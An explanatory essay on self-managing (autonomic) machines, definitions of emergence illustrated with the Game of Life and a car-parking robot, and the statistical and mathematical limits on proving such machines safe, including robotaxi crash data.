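# Unpredictable Outcomes When Self-Managing Machines Meet People, Animals and Other Machines

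## What self-managing machines are and whom they meet

A self-managing machine is a device or program that keeps itself working towards goals people have given it, with little or no help from them. Engineers call such a machine an autonomic system. Software that shifts work between servers in a data centre is an early example. Robotaxis and language-model agents (programs that use a large language model to carry out multi-step tasks) extend the same idea beyond server management.

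These machines act among people, animals and other machines whose behaviour their designers do not control. The results can surprise everyone, even when each part works as its maker intended. Researchers call such a result emergent, meaning that several parties produce it together and nobody designed any of them to produce it.

### The nervous system as a model

The word "autonomic" comes from physiology. The autonomic nervous system sets the heart rate, speeds up breathing during exercise, adjusts the pupils to the light and keeps the body near 98.6°F, all without conscious effort.

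Paul Horn, then IBM's director of research, borrowed the term for computers in a speech to the National Academy of Engineering at Harvard. Ganek and Corbi, in *The dawning of the autonomic computing era* (2003), date the speech to 8 March 2001. A manifesto followed in October. eWeek reported in *IBM Pushes Autonomic Computing* that Horn would launch the campaign on 15 October with a keynote to technology executives in Arizona.

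The argument of IBM's manifesto, *Autonomic Computing* (2001), was largely about labour. Some operating environments had passed 30 million lines of code, written by over 4,000 programmers. Horn cited an estimate that a fully connected world economy might need more than 200 million IT workers, close to the population of the United States at the time. He compared computing with the telephone network, where automatic switching in the 1920s let AT&T grow without running out of operators. He also admitted that engineers would have to build more complex systems underneath to make computing simpler for users.

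IBM had products to sell here, which is a reason to be skeptical of the 200 million figure. Ganek and Corbi cite a more telling figure, that operator error caused about 40 percent of computer outages. They attributed the errors to the complexity of the systems and the pressure to decide in seconds, rather than to poor training.

Two IBM researchers, Kephart and Chess (2003), then turned the slogan into an engineering programme in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, which divided self-management into configuration, optimisation, healing and protection. In their example, an accounting system installs an upgrade of five software modules. Minutes later, its test routines find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately returns to the old version. A diagnostic component then uses the log files and a map of the modules' dependencies to infer which of the three caused the fault,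 and sends a report to a human developer.

### Monitor, analyse, plan, act

The building block in this scheme is the autonomic element, which pairs an ordinary resource, such as a database, printer or server, with software that manages it by repeating a four-step cycle. Ganek and Corbi's example of a server that intermittently freezes for several seconds, losing sales each time, shows how the cycle works.

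1. **Monitor.** Sensors in the server report its current performance to the manager.
2. **Analyse.** The manager compares those readings with records of past problems. The match suggests that the cache, a store of recently used data in fast memory, is too small.
3. **Plan.** The manager selects a new cache setting.
4. **Execute.** The manager applies the setting without interrupting service, ideally before the next freeze, and sends the administrator a report of what it changed.

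The machine then monitors again, and its new readings are partly the result of its own action, so the cycle is a feedback loop. With a household thermostat, for example, the heating comes on, the room warms, the reading rises, and the heating goes off.

Even the thermostat can overheat a room if the radiator stays hot long after the switch has opened. IBM listed similar problems in computing as unsolved, namely how often a system should act, how long a delay it can accept between an action and its effect, and how both affect stability. Large applications are more complicated because they need several control loops at once. *Distributed Control Loop Patterns* describes these loops as usually interacting, so a correction by one manager can disturb the part of the system that another controls.

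Stating the goals is the one job people keep throughout. Kephart and Chess warned that self-management would greatly reduce human error in general but greatly magnify any error in the goals. A mistyped setting breaks one server, but a bad policy is carried out by thousands of managers, and the damage is hard to trace back to the policy because its effects are indirect.

### Autonomic and autonomous

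In *Autonomic Computing*, Fink and Frincke (2007), who both worked on computer security at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, give an example of a bad policy. They imagine an automated manager that buys internet capacity for an online shop. It is instructed to spend as little as possible while covering the peak demand predicted from the past seven days.

In a hypothetical case, the busiest hour of the past week brought 1,000 visitors to a shop's website, so the manager buys capacity for 1,000 an hour. The next day a holiday sale begins and 3,000 arrive in an hour. The site does not respond to two thirds of them, on what should have been the shop's best day of the year. The manager followed its policy exactly, but the policy did not account for holidays.

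This manager also commits the company's money, which a cache-tuning manager does not. Fink and Frincke use that difference to distinguish "autonomic" from "autonomous". "Autonomic", in its traditional sense, means that normal operations continue without interruption or any need for intervention. "Autonomous" also implies that the system has its own needs and freedom to act. They thought Kephart's vision had already moved from autonomic to autonomous, which is understandable because his systems look for new software, negotiate service agreements and turn down requests that do not fit their goals. Once software signs agreements, someone has to establish who is bound by them and how a human can renegotiate them.

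The distinction is useful but imprecise, because "normal operations" covers whatever an organisation has got used to. Ganek and Corbi describe five levels of automation, from manual work at the bottom to management by business policy at the top. At the third level, the software recommends actions for staff to approve, and at the fourth it acts without their approval. A company can therefore move much of the way between the two terms by removing an approval step, without changing what the software can do.

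Later writers have mostly used "autonomic" and "autonomous" interchangeably. In *Autonomic Networking*, Behringer, Pritikin and colleagues (2015) defined terms for the Internet Research Task Force, which studies long-term questions about the internet. They distinguish "autonomic" from "automatic". A start-up script is automatic because it executes fixed steps, and somebody may have to rewrite it when its surroundings change. An autonomic function adapts by itself, under high-level guidance such as "optimize my network for energy efficiency", and a human administrator can always overrule it. But they also call this property "system-level autonomy".

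An autonomous system chooses its own actions in a changing environment, and many authors would call the same machine autonomic. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, calls the difficulty of building autonomous systems "autonomic complexity", and a year later he and two colleagues proposed "autonomics" as the name for the study of these systems. Whether a machine is called autonomous or autonomic is therefore a poor guide to what it can do.

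### A robot that parks cars

*Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019), the paper that proposed the name, opens with a deliberately modest example, a robot that parks customers' cars. The robot is far simpler than a self-driving car in city traffic, but a customer or regulator could still fairly ask whether it will detect a child left in the back seat or a pet asleep under the car, and what it will do if it does. They could also ask how it will respond if somebody runs after it shouting or stands in its way.

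Harel and colleagues define autonomous behaviour by five functions, which the system must carry out with little or no intervention from people or other systems. The parking robot could make a mistake in any of the five.

**Perception** turns raw signals into relevant information. A cat under a car is small, still and close to the ground, so a robot whose sensors are all at bumper height may receive no signal from it. A child behind glass, perhaps under a blanket, may also be hard to detect.

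**Reflection** uses that information to build and update a model of the surroundings. In Sifakis's account, the changes a machine detects must match patterns already in its store of knowledge. If the designers gave the robot a category for "car" but none for "car with someone inside", the robot can't fit a faint movement behind the window into its model.

**Goal management** selects the goals that matter in the current situation. A car can usually park quickly, avoid scratching its paint and protect living creatures at the same time, but these goals conflict when a cat is under the car.

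**Planning** computes a course of action for the selected goals. The robot might wait, sound a horn or call an attendant. Waiting could take hours, and a horn may scare the cat under the next car.

**Self-adaptation** changes a system's goals, and how it selects goals and makes plans, as it gains experience. If the robot raises forty alarms in a month and every one turns out to be for a coat on the back seat, it may learn to treat shapes on back seats as unimportant. That lesson is reasonable given the forty coats, but it could lead the robot to ignore a child.

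The person standing in the way is comparatively easy to detect, but it is harder to know why they are there. They may be the parent who has just remembered the child, a teenager having fun, or a thief who wants the car to stay where it is. A robot that always stops is safe for the parent, but it also lets any bystander control it. A robot that sometimes edges forward has to tell these people apart, and its designers would have to specify in advance how it should do so.

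Sifakis classes a thermostat as automated but not autonomous because it switches between two modes at fixed temperatures and its readings need no interpretation. A chess-playing robot has to make hard choices about goals and plans, but it can see the whole board and the rules never change. A self-driving car faces difficulties in every function at once, including interpreting its readings, choosing goals and planning.

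In 2018 he required an autonomous agent to have at least one of the five functions, but his 2019 definition requires all five. The stricter definition suits the parking robot better, since a failure in any one function is enough to hurt the cat.

### People, animals and other machines

People change their behaviour after watching a machine for a while. A sign can also show them where to stand, and a voice can warn them that a car is about to move. Harel and colleagues expect pedestrians and drivers to adapt to robots, but they may either keep farther away from robots than from one another or take more liberties with them.

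People must also be able to communicate with the machine, which is harder than it sounds. Fink and Frincke imagined a factory worker who drops a contact lens in front of a delivery vehicle whose sensors cannot detect it, and asked how the worker could stop the vehicle at once. Some people will also study a machine to exploit it. They were certain that attackers would learn to adapt to autonomic systems and use them for their own ends.

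Animals adapt too, but a designer can't explain anything to them. Suppose the robot always leaves recently driven cars in the same quiet corner. A cat may learn that the corner is warm in the evenings. The designer can influence the cat only through its surroundings, with a barrier, a sound or a delay before the wheels turn, and then has to find out how the cat responds. Harel and colleagues extend this point to a small delivery vehicle crossing a livestock show, where people, machines and animals all move at once. The vehicle would have to do more than avoid collisions, because a quiet vehicle that suddenly appears beside someone can startle them without touching them.

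Machines often respond before a person has read the first alert, and they vary widely in how much they have in common. Two parking robots of the same make may meet in a narrow aisle and both wait because they run the same rule. Two robots from different makers may have no common signal and no information about each other's rules. Behringer and colleagues point out that machines that form a feedback loop with one another must first discover each other and then negotiate in both directions, so top-down commands are a poor fit.

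A rule that makes sense for one organisation can harm another. In a case from Fink and Frincke, one organisation's defences disconnect it from a shared network at any sign of a computer worm. The disconnection cuts off a service that a second organisation needs from moment to moment, even if the worm would never have reached that organisation.

### The problem as engineers stated it in 2003

Kephart and Chess, founders of the field, anticipated this. They wrote that finding ways to understand, control and design emergent behaviour was "a challenge at the heart of autonomic computing". They expected self-management itself to arise at least as much from interactions among elements as from the workings of each one, and those same interactions could also make the systems misbehave. They compared self-management to the social intelligence of an ant colony, which arises from interactions among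 individual ants.

They saw two tasks. The first is to predict the behaviour of the whole from the rules of its parts. The second is to find rules for the parts that would produce a desired behaviour of the whole. They considered the second task difficult because emergent behaviour is nonlinear, so a small change in a local rule may produce a large change in the result. Nobody yet knew the fundamental limits on what could be achieved this way, and there were no practical design methods. They added that a system whose parts also learn from one another is not guaranteed ever to settle down.

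Even this was a fairly easy version of the problem. Kephart and Chess were mostly concerned with software elements, which all have rules written by designers, though rarely by the same one. The maker of the parking robot writes the robot's rules, but the cat, the child's parent and the teenager in the aisle follow their own.

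## What makes an outcome emergent or unpredictable

The cat and the teenager make the parking garage hard to analyse, because nobody knows what rules they follow. In the 1960s the mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life, a much simpler world whose rules are all known. It is a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every tick, a living cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next tick.

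Three living cells in a vertical row become a horizontal row after one tick. The top and bottom cells die because they have only one living neighbour each, while the middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells to its left and right have three each, so they come alive. After another tick, the row is vertical again.

Another arrangement, the glider, has five living cells. After four ticks the same shape reappears one cell further along the diagonal, and if nothing blocks it, it travels forever. Yet no cell moves, and the rule contains nothing about movement. Researchers often use the glider to test definitions of emergence, and the three main definitions give different results for it.

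### Surprise

In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère wanted to stop their colleagues from using the word "emergent" too freely. They observed that programmers debug a bank's accounting program when it misbehaves, but when a society of artificial agents does something odd, researchers may call it "emergent behavior" without investigating further.

One test for emergence has three conditions. A designer describes the local interactions of the parts in one language. An observer who knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole in a different language. The link between those interactions and that behaviour is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

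They applied it to a simulated ant that turns left on black cells and right on white ones, repainting each cell as it goes. Over tens of thousands of moves the ant builds a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends indefinitely, and they judged this emergent. A robot that avoids obstacles and seeks walls ends up following walls, but they judged that not emergent, because anyone who knows the first two behaviours can work out the third. Flocking in simulated birds was a clear case in 1987, but they conceded that it might no longer count as emergent because its wide use in computer graphics had made it unsurprising.

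Stepney, Polack and Turner object in *Engineering Emergence* that, if emergence requires surprise, gliders would be emergent only the first time somebody sees them, and not even then if a friend has mentioned them. Ronald and Sipper (2001) focus on how easily the surprise wears off once the observer thinks about the design. This rules out surprises that fade quickly, like those of a magician's trick, but whether something counts as emergent still depends on who is watching. Surprise works less well as a definition of emergence than as a sign that an engineer's understanding of the system was wrong.

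### Results that nobody can divide among the parts

Engineers usually design by functional decomposition, splitting the job of the whole into smaller jobs and giving one to each part. In a car's brakes, the pedal takes the driver's push, the fluid carries it and the pads grip the disc, so each part does a recognisable share of the stopping. On the second account, a result is emergent if nobody can divide the work of producing it among the parts in this way.

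Stepney and colleagues describe a similar failure in software. Refinement is a mathematical procedure for turning an abstract specification into a design that provably meets it. The proof has to relate the terms of the specification to those of the design. Refinement worked for an electronic purse system, where transfers of money in the specification could be related to messages and changing balances in the design. In the Game of Life, the high-level description is about gliders that move and collide, while the low-level one is about fixed cells that switch on and off. Stepney and colleagues argue that these descriptions are too different for classical refinement to connect.

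On this account, the glider is emergent however many people have seen it. Stepney and colleagues also call the purse transfers weakly emergent, and they treat emergence as a matter of degree that depends on how much the two languages differ. They suggest ways to measure the difference but set no threshold, so it is hard to decide which outcomes count as emergent. An outcome may also look indivisible only because nobody has found the right way to divide it yet.

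The account also has no bearing on prediction. The glider's movement is predictable even though nobody can assign each cell a share of it. After 400 ticks, the glider will be 100 cells further along the diagonal.

### Results that somebody has to simulate

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines emergence in terms of prediction. A state of a whole system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules of the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. The word "weak" distinguishes this idea from strong emergence, in which the whole has causal powers that do not come from its parts. Bedau found strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic".

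A lone glider's path is not weakly emergent, because once someone has worked through four ticks, a single division gives its position at tick 4,000. Whether a random scatter of living cells will soon produce a glider is weakly emergent, because in general nobody can tell without running the simulation. In one of Bedau's two examples, a glider was appearing by tick 26, and in the other there was still none at tick 115.

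His best example is the R pentomino, five living cells arranged a little like the letter R. It grows irregularly and throws off gliders for 1,103 ticks, then settles into a stable state that fits in an area of 51 by 109 cells. Nobody knows how to work out that result without working through the ticks one by one.

The two definitions therefore classify the glider differently and the R pentomino the same way. The decomposition definition depends on whether a designer could have assigned the result to particular parts, while Bedau's depends on whether anyone could have known the result without running the system. The second question usually matters more to someone about to switch on a machine.

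According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, some philosophers object that Bedau has described a limit on what people can know, not a feature of the world. Bedau replies that even a fantastically fast calculator would still have to go through every step. This is a fair reply if there really is no shortcut, but Bedau admits that he has good evidence and no proof of this for the R pentomino.

His definition is also very broad. He accepts that a knife's ability to slice bread may be weakly emergent relative to its molecules. Weak emergence is common, so finding it in a machine is no reason for alarm.

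### Computational irreducibility

The idea that some processes have no shortcut is best known from Stephen Wolfram, who called them computationally irreducible. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) explains it with a process that does have shortcuts. A bacterium and all its descendants divide in two every generation, so after 20 generations there are 1,048,576 bacteria. Adding each new bacterium separately takes 1,048,575 additions. Doubling the total each generation takes 20 steps, and computing 2²⁰ by repeated squaring takes about five multiplications.

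If a process is irreducible, there is no shortcut to predicting its outcome. Wolfram studied 256 simple rules for colouring rows of cells black or white. Some rules produce patterns that become uniform or repeat, which a simple model can predict. Others produce patterns that look random or mix order with randomness, and he claimed that the only way to learn the outcome of these rules is to run them.

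Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that computational irreducibility implies much less than people think. The firmest support for Wolfram's claim is the halting problem, the result that no single procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. This result applies to the Game of Life too, because gliders and other patterns can serve as the parts of a general-purpose computer. But separate procedures may still give correct answers for large families of cases. On other readings, irreducibility excludes only perfectly precise prediction. By that standard every natural phenomenon is unpredictable, which makes the word useless, and irreducibility does not rule out rougher forecasts.

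Two variants of the Game of Life in Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* support this argument. In the first, birth and survival both require exactly three living neighbours, and every starting pattern quickly shrinks to a few small, stable remnants. In the second, both require exactly two, and almost every pattern grows into a spreading chaos. Predicting which cells will be alive requires running the system, but it is safe to forecast that a pattern will shrink under the first rule and spread under the second.

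Conway's original rule has no such typical behaviour, but its overall properties can still be forecast. In *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022), simple models of the whole grid predicted them easily once fitted to simulation data, while a model built up from the cell rules failed. So someone who has watched a system run may forecast it better than someone who has only read its rules, at least while conditions stay similar.

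### Fromm's types, applied to interacting AI

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, use a classification by Fromm that sorts emergence by its feedback loops.

| Type | Feedback from the whole to its parts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I, simple | None | A clock showing the time; waves on water |
| II, weak | A loop, either stable or unstable | A nuclear chain reaction (unstable) |
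| III, multiple | Many loops, or parts that adapt | Filter bubbles on social media; the evolution of zebra stripes |
| IV, strong | Entirely new systems on several levels | Life; culture |

They consider types II and III relevant to interacting AI. One of their examples is a language model that learns from web pages, some of which earlier models wrote. If people correct the false statements first, the quality of the web can hold steady, which is stable type II. If software collects the pages uncorrected, each model repeats the previous model's errors and adds its own, which is unstable type II.

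The classification is a reasonable guide to where trouble may start. Darius and colleagues say that the exact effect cannot be predicted from the structure of the interactions, but the type indicates what form to expect. They also call emergent behaviour an "uncontrollable risk", which is hard to reconcile with their example, where human correction keeps the loop stable. Fromm and Bedau use "weak" differently. An idealised chain reaction grows by a simple formula, so it is type II (weak) for Fromm but not weakly emergent for Bedau.

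### Faults, noise and attacks

Darius and colleagues count faults in technical systems, including a broken part in a watch, as type I emergence. This use of the word is unhelpful because a watchmaker can replace a broken part, whereas replacing a working part with an identical one doesn't change how the parts interact.

Suppose two parking robots are stuck facing each other in an aisle. There are at least four possible explanations:

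- **A component fault.** One robot's brake has jammed. It would be stuck in an empty aisle too, and a new brake solves the problem.
- **Random noise.** Interference garbled one message. If the robots meet again in the same way, they will probably pass.
- **A deliberate attack.** Somebody is transmitting a false "wait" signal. One party wanted this result.
- **An emergent outcome.** Both robots pass every individual test, and both follow the rule "wait until the other has gone". They will get stuck every time they meet like this.

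The emergent case is the most regular of the four and the easiest to reproduce in a test with two robots, but it would never appear in a test with only one.

Real incidents can combine these causes. A thief who knows the rule could send two robots into the same aisle on purpose, exploiting an interaction that the makers had overlooked. Investigators have to look for the cause in each case, which is why Ronald and colleagues disliked the use of "emergent" as a reason to stop looking.

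### Four things people mean by "unpredictable"

An emergent outcome can be entirely predictable. Suppose a thermostat switches the heating at 20°C, but the radiator responds ten minutes late. If the room warms by 0.1°C a minute while the radiator is on and cools at the same rate while it is off, the temperature will swing between 19°C and 21°C and back every 40 minutes. With a twenty-minute delay, it would swing between 18°C and 22°C. The swing is emergent because nobody designed the thermostat or the radiator to produce it and neither would do so alone, but it can easily be calculated from the delay and the rate at which the temperature changes.

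A coin toss is unpredictable but not emergent, because the result doesn't come from several parties interacting. Nobody can say whether a single toss will land heads, but the total over many tosses is easier to predict. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads will be between about 470 and 530 roughly 95 times out of 100.

It helps to separate four ideas that "unpredictable" often covers.

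An outcome is **unforeseen** if nobody thought of it. Whoever wrote the online shop's buying policy didn't foresee the holiday rush, although they could have predicted it from a calendar.

An outcome is **unforeseeable** if nobody could have thought of it with the knowledge and methods of the time. This is a much stronger claim than calling it unforeseen, and it is very hard to establish. A company that never ran a simulation can't fairly call a result unforeseeable if a simulation would have shown it.

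An outcome is **unpredictable in detail** if people can foresee its kind but not its exact time, place or course. A garage owner knows that a cat will eventually sleep under a car, but not which car or which night. Chaotic behaviour in machines that learn from one another is also unpredictable in detail.

An outcome is **uncontrolled** if nobody can prevent, limit or stop it in time, whether or not anyone can predict it. A tenant may be able to predict the room's temperature swing to the minute but have no access to the thermostat. Control also does not require prediction. A closed garage door keeps the cat out without anyone having to predict where it would have walked, and a guarantee about a machine's behaviour can work the same way.

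Simulation is better at predicting closed systems than open ones. The R pentomino is a closed system, so every run settles at tick 1,103. Bedau points out that predicting an open system would require knowing in advance every accidental change from outside. A simulated garage can show that two robots will block each other, but not when a real cat will walk in.

### Does control disappear?

Fink and Frincke warn that autonomic systems with enough freedom may behave in ways nobody can predict, and they support this by quoting the writer Kevin Kelly: "Wherever the word 'emergent' appears, there disappears human control". But Kelly's remark is about control, not prediction, and the thermostat and the garage door show that one is possible without the other.

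Taken literally, the remark is false. Stepney and colleagues class computer memory as an emergent property of logic gates wired in loops, and programmers routinely control it. People have also arranged gliders into working logic circuits, and an engineer can reduce the thermostat's swing by shortening the delay. In all three cases, though, one designer sets the rules and the starting conditions. Stepney and colleagues believe that engineers can design emergent systems, but they warn that merely removing central control is "more a recipe for anarchy than for emergence". Their project, on microscopic robots that would stop bleeding, was a feasibility study.

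Fink and Frincke also thought people could regain control. They proposed a hierarchy of software agents in which the top level explains a swarm's activity to a human administrator and passes the administrator's policy down. One person could then influence many machines from a single point.

Kelly is right about direct control, since nobody can steer a simulated flock by writing its route into one bird. But anybody who can change the rules, the delays or the surroundings still has indirect control. His remark is most accurate when different people control these, as with the two organisations whose worm defences affected each other. Each could change only its own half of the arrangement, even if both could predict the outcome perfectly.

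## Why designers cannot list every situation in advance

Designers cannot control the cat or the teenager, and they cannot prepare the machine for everything either could do. For a thermostat, they can list every situation it could meet, choose the right response to each and check that the thermostat produces it. This method fails in an open environment because new objects, parties and events can appear after the machine goes into service.

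The argument has four premises:

1. Some things the machine will meet do not exist yet, or its designers have never come across them.
2. Familiar things combine in more ways than anyone can check.
3. Designers cannot describe some situations, or the right response to them, precisely enough for a machine.
4. Testing cannot show that the remaining failures are rare enough.

Testing matters here because a company could give up on the list, run its machine for a long time and count the failures instead.

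### Five reasons the list stays incomplete

Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that an engineer cannot predict every condition an autonomous system may encounter. They give five reasons, all of which apply to the parking robot.

- **Inventions.** People will invent things after the robot goes on sale, and its owner may never install the updates. A robot designed in 2010 would have had no category for a rental scooter lying in the aisle.
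- **Cost.** Developers leave out some unlikely events to save time and money, and rely on somebody nearby to help.
- **Unfamiliar places.** A successful robot sells around the world, including in places its developers know little about.
- **Combinations.** The surroundings contain too many variables and actors for any testing tool to work through all their combinations.
- **Attacks.** Criminals and hostile states look for weaknesses, which are the cases the developers did not prepare for.

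Cost is the weakest of these reasons, since developers foresaw the events and chose to skip them. With a bigger budget, they could cover some of them. Attacks are a more serious problem. A gap that a robot would encounter by chance once in a million trips may be tolerable if nobody triggers it deliberately, but an attacker can trigger it on the first trip.

Marron and colleagues also suggest ways to make the list longer. Developers of a car for quiet suburbs can imagine it in a medieval alley packed with tourists, then ask which of the problems there could also occur in the suburbs. If the pedestrians in a simulation all behave alike, the developers can ask what the car would do about a street juggler. This is good practice, but it only adds situations that somebody thinks of.

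### 95 trillion cases

Suppose the parking robot's designers describe a garage by 20 features, such as the lighting, the wetness of the floor and the distance to the nearest person, and allow each feature only five values. That gives 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. A simulator that checks one combination every millisecond would need about 3,000 years to finish. Adding a 21st feature would increase that to about 15,000 years.

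Situations also unfold over time. If the right response depends on both the present combination and the previous one, there are 95 trillion squared cases, or about 9 × 10²⁷.

These numbers make the problem look harder than it is, because most features don't matter most of the time. A cat under the car calls for the same response whatever the colour of the walls. If every failure depended on just two features, testers would need to cover only 4,750 pairs of values. Each test covers 190 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen tests could be enough.

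But nobody knows beforehand how many features a failure depends on. A robot may detect a black cat and work normally on a wet floor or in low sun, yet miss a black cat on a wet floor in low sun. Harel and colleagues therefore consider the fraction of states tested an insufficient measure of safety, although they want engineers to measure it. The 20 features also include only those the designers thought of.

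### Situations that designers cannot yet specify

Harel and colleagues imagine an employer who replaces a cleaner with a robot for the first time. The robot's specification could list actions, such as where to sweep, list the kinds of dirt to remove, or describe how the floors and shelves should look afterwards. Any of these could leave out what to do about a lamp whose cable is in the way. A human cleaner would unplug the lamp, clean the corner and plug it in again without instructions.

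Competing goals make the designer's task even harder. Harel and colleagues think it is often close to impossible to state what a system should do when its goals conflict, even for one known situation and even in ordinary language. Courts, for example, can spend a long time debating whether one person's decision was reasonable.

Marron and colleagues define an object as unexpected if the system has no category for it, or has one but cannot connect the object to it while running. Many databases record an object only as a member of a known class, so software built this way may misclassify or drop an unfamiliar object. The alternative is to record an object's properties first. In their example, a "dangerous species" is any living thing with big eyes, big teeth or the ability to crawl. A robot using this definition can treat a snake as dangerous without having a category for snakes, but it could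 also treat a crawling baby as dangerous.

Poor descriptions also make tests misleading. Suppose a delivery robot drives between two posts set slightly further apart than its width. The tester records a pass, but the robot may have misclassified one of the posts and taken the right path by luck.

These papers date from 2019 and 2020, and part of this premise is now outdated. Sifakis (2026) writes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that machine learning can interpret images, speech and text at close to human level. A current model could probably describe the scooter in the aisle without a prepared category for it. But the robot would still have to weigh its goals to decide what to do about the scooter when a customer is in a hurry, and better perception helps little with that.

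### The rule of three

A company might reply that it needs no list if its machine almost never fails. The difficulty is proving it.

Suppose a machine fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 percent:

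(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. After *n* trials with no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons use the rule of three when they have data on more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a death can rule out a death rate much above 3 percent, but cannot claim that the risk is zero.

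Sifakis wants machines that perform safety-critical tasks to fail only about once every 100 million hours, which he considers currently impossible with AI components. By the rule of three, demonstrating this failure rate by testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for one machine. A single failure would raise the required testing time to about 474 million hours.

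A fleet of ten thousand machines running day and night would collect 300 million hours in less than three and a half years, if nobody changed them in the meantime. Harel and colleagues noted in 2019 that Tesla might update its cars' software every month. To collect that many hours between monthly updates, a company would need about 411,000 machines running without a break.

Some statisticians object that the rule of three ignores what people knew before the first trial. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and that analysts should include all the available information. If simulations and component tests justified as much confidence as 200 million failure-free hours, another 100 million would meet Sifakis's target. This is right in principle, but simulations that contain only the situations designers listed are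 weak evidence about the others.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future use. A blackout that switches off every traffic light in a city affects all its robotaxis at once, so a thousand cars getting through one blackout provides much less evidence than cars getting through a thousand separate blackouts.

### Robotaxi mileage

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

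*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. By the rule of three, autonomous vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. Kalra (2016) estimated in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 100 cars driving around the clock would take more than 12 years to cover the necessary distance, while 10,000 would take six weeks.

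Showing that a fleet is modestly safer than human drivers takes much longer. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers at the benchmark rate would have about 55 deaths, and a fleet that is 20 percent safer would have about 44. Chance can move a count of 44 up or down by six or seven, so a difference of 11 is barely large enough to be convincing.

Harel and colleagues criticise manufacturers who argue, "I've driven a hundred million miles without an accident, so it's safe." The rule of three gives an upper limit of three accidents per 100 million miles for that record. This is far below RAND's benchmark of 190 reported crashes over the same distance, but it is above the benchmark of 1.09 deaths, so the record would not show that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

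Robotaxis have now covered this kind of distance. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the largest publisher of such data, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around five American cities. It reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, about 3 instead of 58.

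Three of the areas had no serious-injury crashes at all, so the rule of three applies to them.

| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Upper limit on serious-injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, the clean record is strong evidence that the cars are in fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In Austin, the record is barely enough to support that conclusion. The evidence from Atlanta is weaker, because human drivers would have averaged about two such crashes over the same distance and would have had none about 15 percent of the time by luck.

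Waymo collected and analysed these figures itself, but it uses crash reports that the federal government requires, and it publishes its data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, made an independent comparison, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

Robotaxi companies have to report many scrapes that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police, so the researchers judged each incident by whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles, only 22 percent met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. They also had 81 percent fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure for the longer period. In Austin, Waymo's cars did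 4 percent worse than human drivers, but the sample was small.

No similar comparison exists for Waymo's competitors because, according to IIHS, they do not publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) identifies the same limitation in earlier studies of crash rates.

There is now good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people where they operate. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, and Waymo itself says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. The figures cover surface streets but not freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The cars can also request information from a human agent in uncommon situations, so the record is partly due to those agents.

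Waymo argues that its crash rates could not be so low if its cars failed to handle many of the challenging situations that people handle. That is a fair point about situations that arise every few million miles. But a situation that arises once in a billion miles has about a 76 percent chance of not having happened at all in 271 million miles. If it hasn't happened, the crash rate contains no information about it.

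### What Rice's theorem and Apt and Kozen's result rule out

A mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has tested, but two well-known results limit how far computers can produce such proofs automatically.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the halting problem to other questions about what a program computes, rather than how it is written. No single procedure can answer such a question correctly for all programs, unless the answer is the same for every program.

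Suppose a checker could determine, for any program, whether it will ever unlock a car's doors. For any program X, we can write a new program that first runs X, with no access to the doors, and then unlocks them. The new program unlocks the doors exactly when X stops, so the checker could determine whether any program stops. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve.

Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved a related result in *Limits for Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems* (1986). If each parking robot has a finite number of states, a computer can in principle check a garage with any given number of robots by going through every state. But Apt and Kozen showed that no general procedure can decide, for every such family of systems, whether a property holds for every number of robots. This is because a system with *n* parts can imitate the first *n* steps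 of any computer program, so asking whether something goes wrong at some size can amount to asking whether the program ever stops.

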